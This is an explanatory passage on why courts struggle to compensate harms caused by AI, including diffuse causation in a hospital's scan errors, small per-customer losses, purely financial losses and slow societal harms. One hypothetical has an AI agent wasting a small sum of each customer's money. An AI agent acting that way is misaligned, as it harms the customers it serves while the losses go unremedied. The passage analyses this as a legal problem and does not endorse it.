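Many people never learn that they have a claim, for instance because they don't know that a hospital used AI to read their scans. Others know about the harm but can't prove its cause. Suppose that a hospital's doctors used to miss eight growths a year, and now miss 14 because they have lost practice at working without AI. The change harmed six patients, but nobody can tell which. Each of the 14 has a 43 per cent chance of being one of them. Civil courts usually require a cause to be more likely than not, so all 14 could lose, even though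 the hospital certainly harmed six. (Some courts award part of the damages for a lost chance of recovery.)

If an agent wastes a small amount of each customer's money, such as €20, no single customer will pay a lawyer to recover it. Where the law allows group actions, customers can combine their claims if their situations are similar enough.

Some other losses are large, but courts don't compensate them. In many countries, negligence law gives people little protection against purely financial loss if they have no contract with the defendant. When a change to a search algorithm sends readers away from independent news sites, the sites may have no legal right to the traffic, and their readers have even less of a claim to the reporting that disappears. Companies don't mention such harms in their filings to investors, which is consistent with their facing little legal risk from them.

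Slow harms are the hardest to litigate. An applicant whom ten employers reject on the same model's recommendation could perhaps sue if the model discriminated on illegal grounds, such as race or sex. If its assessment of her was merely wrong, she probably has no claim against any of them. And if people gradually lose influence over their government because it no longer needs their work, there is no date of injury and no defendant whose conduct caused it. Voters and legislators can still respond to such a change, but they have to act without waiting for a victim to win a case.
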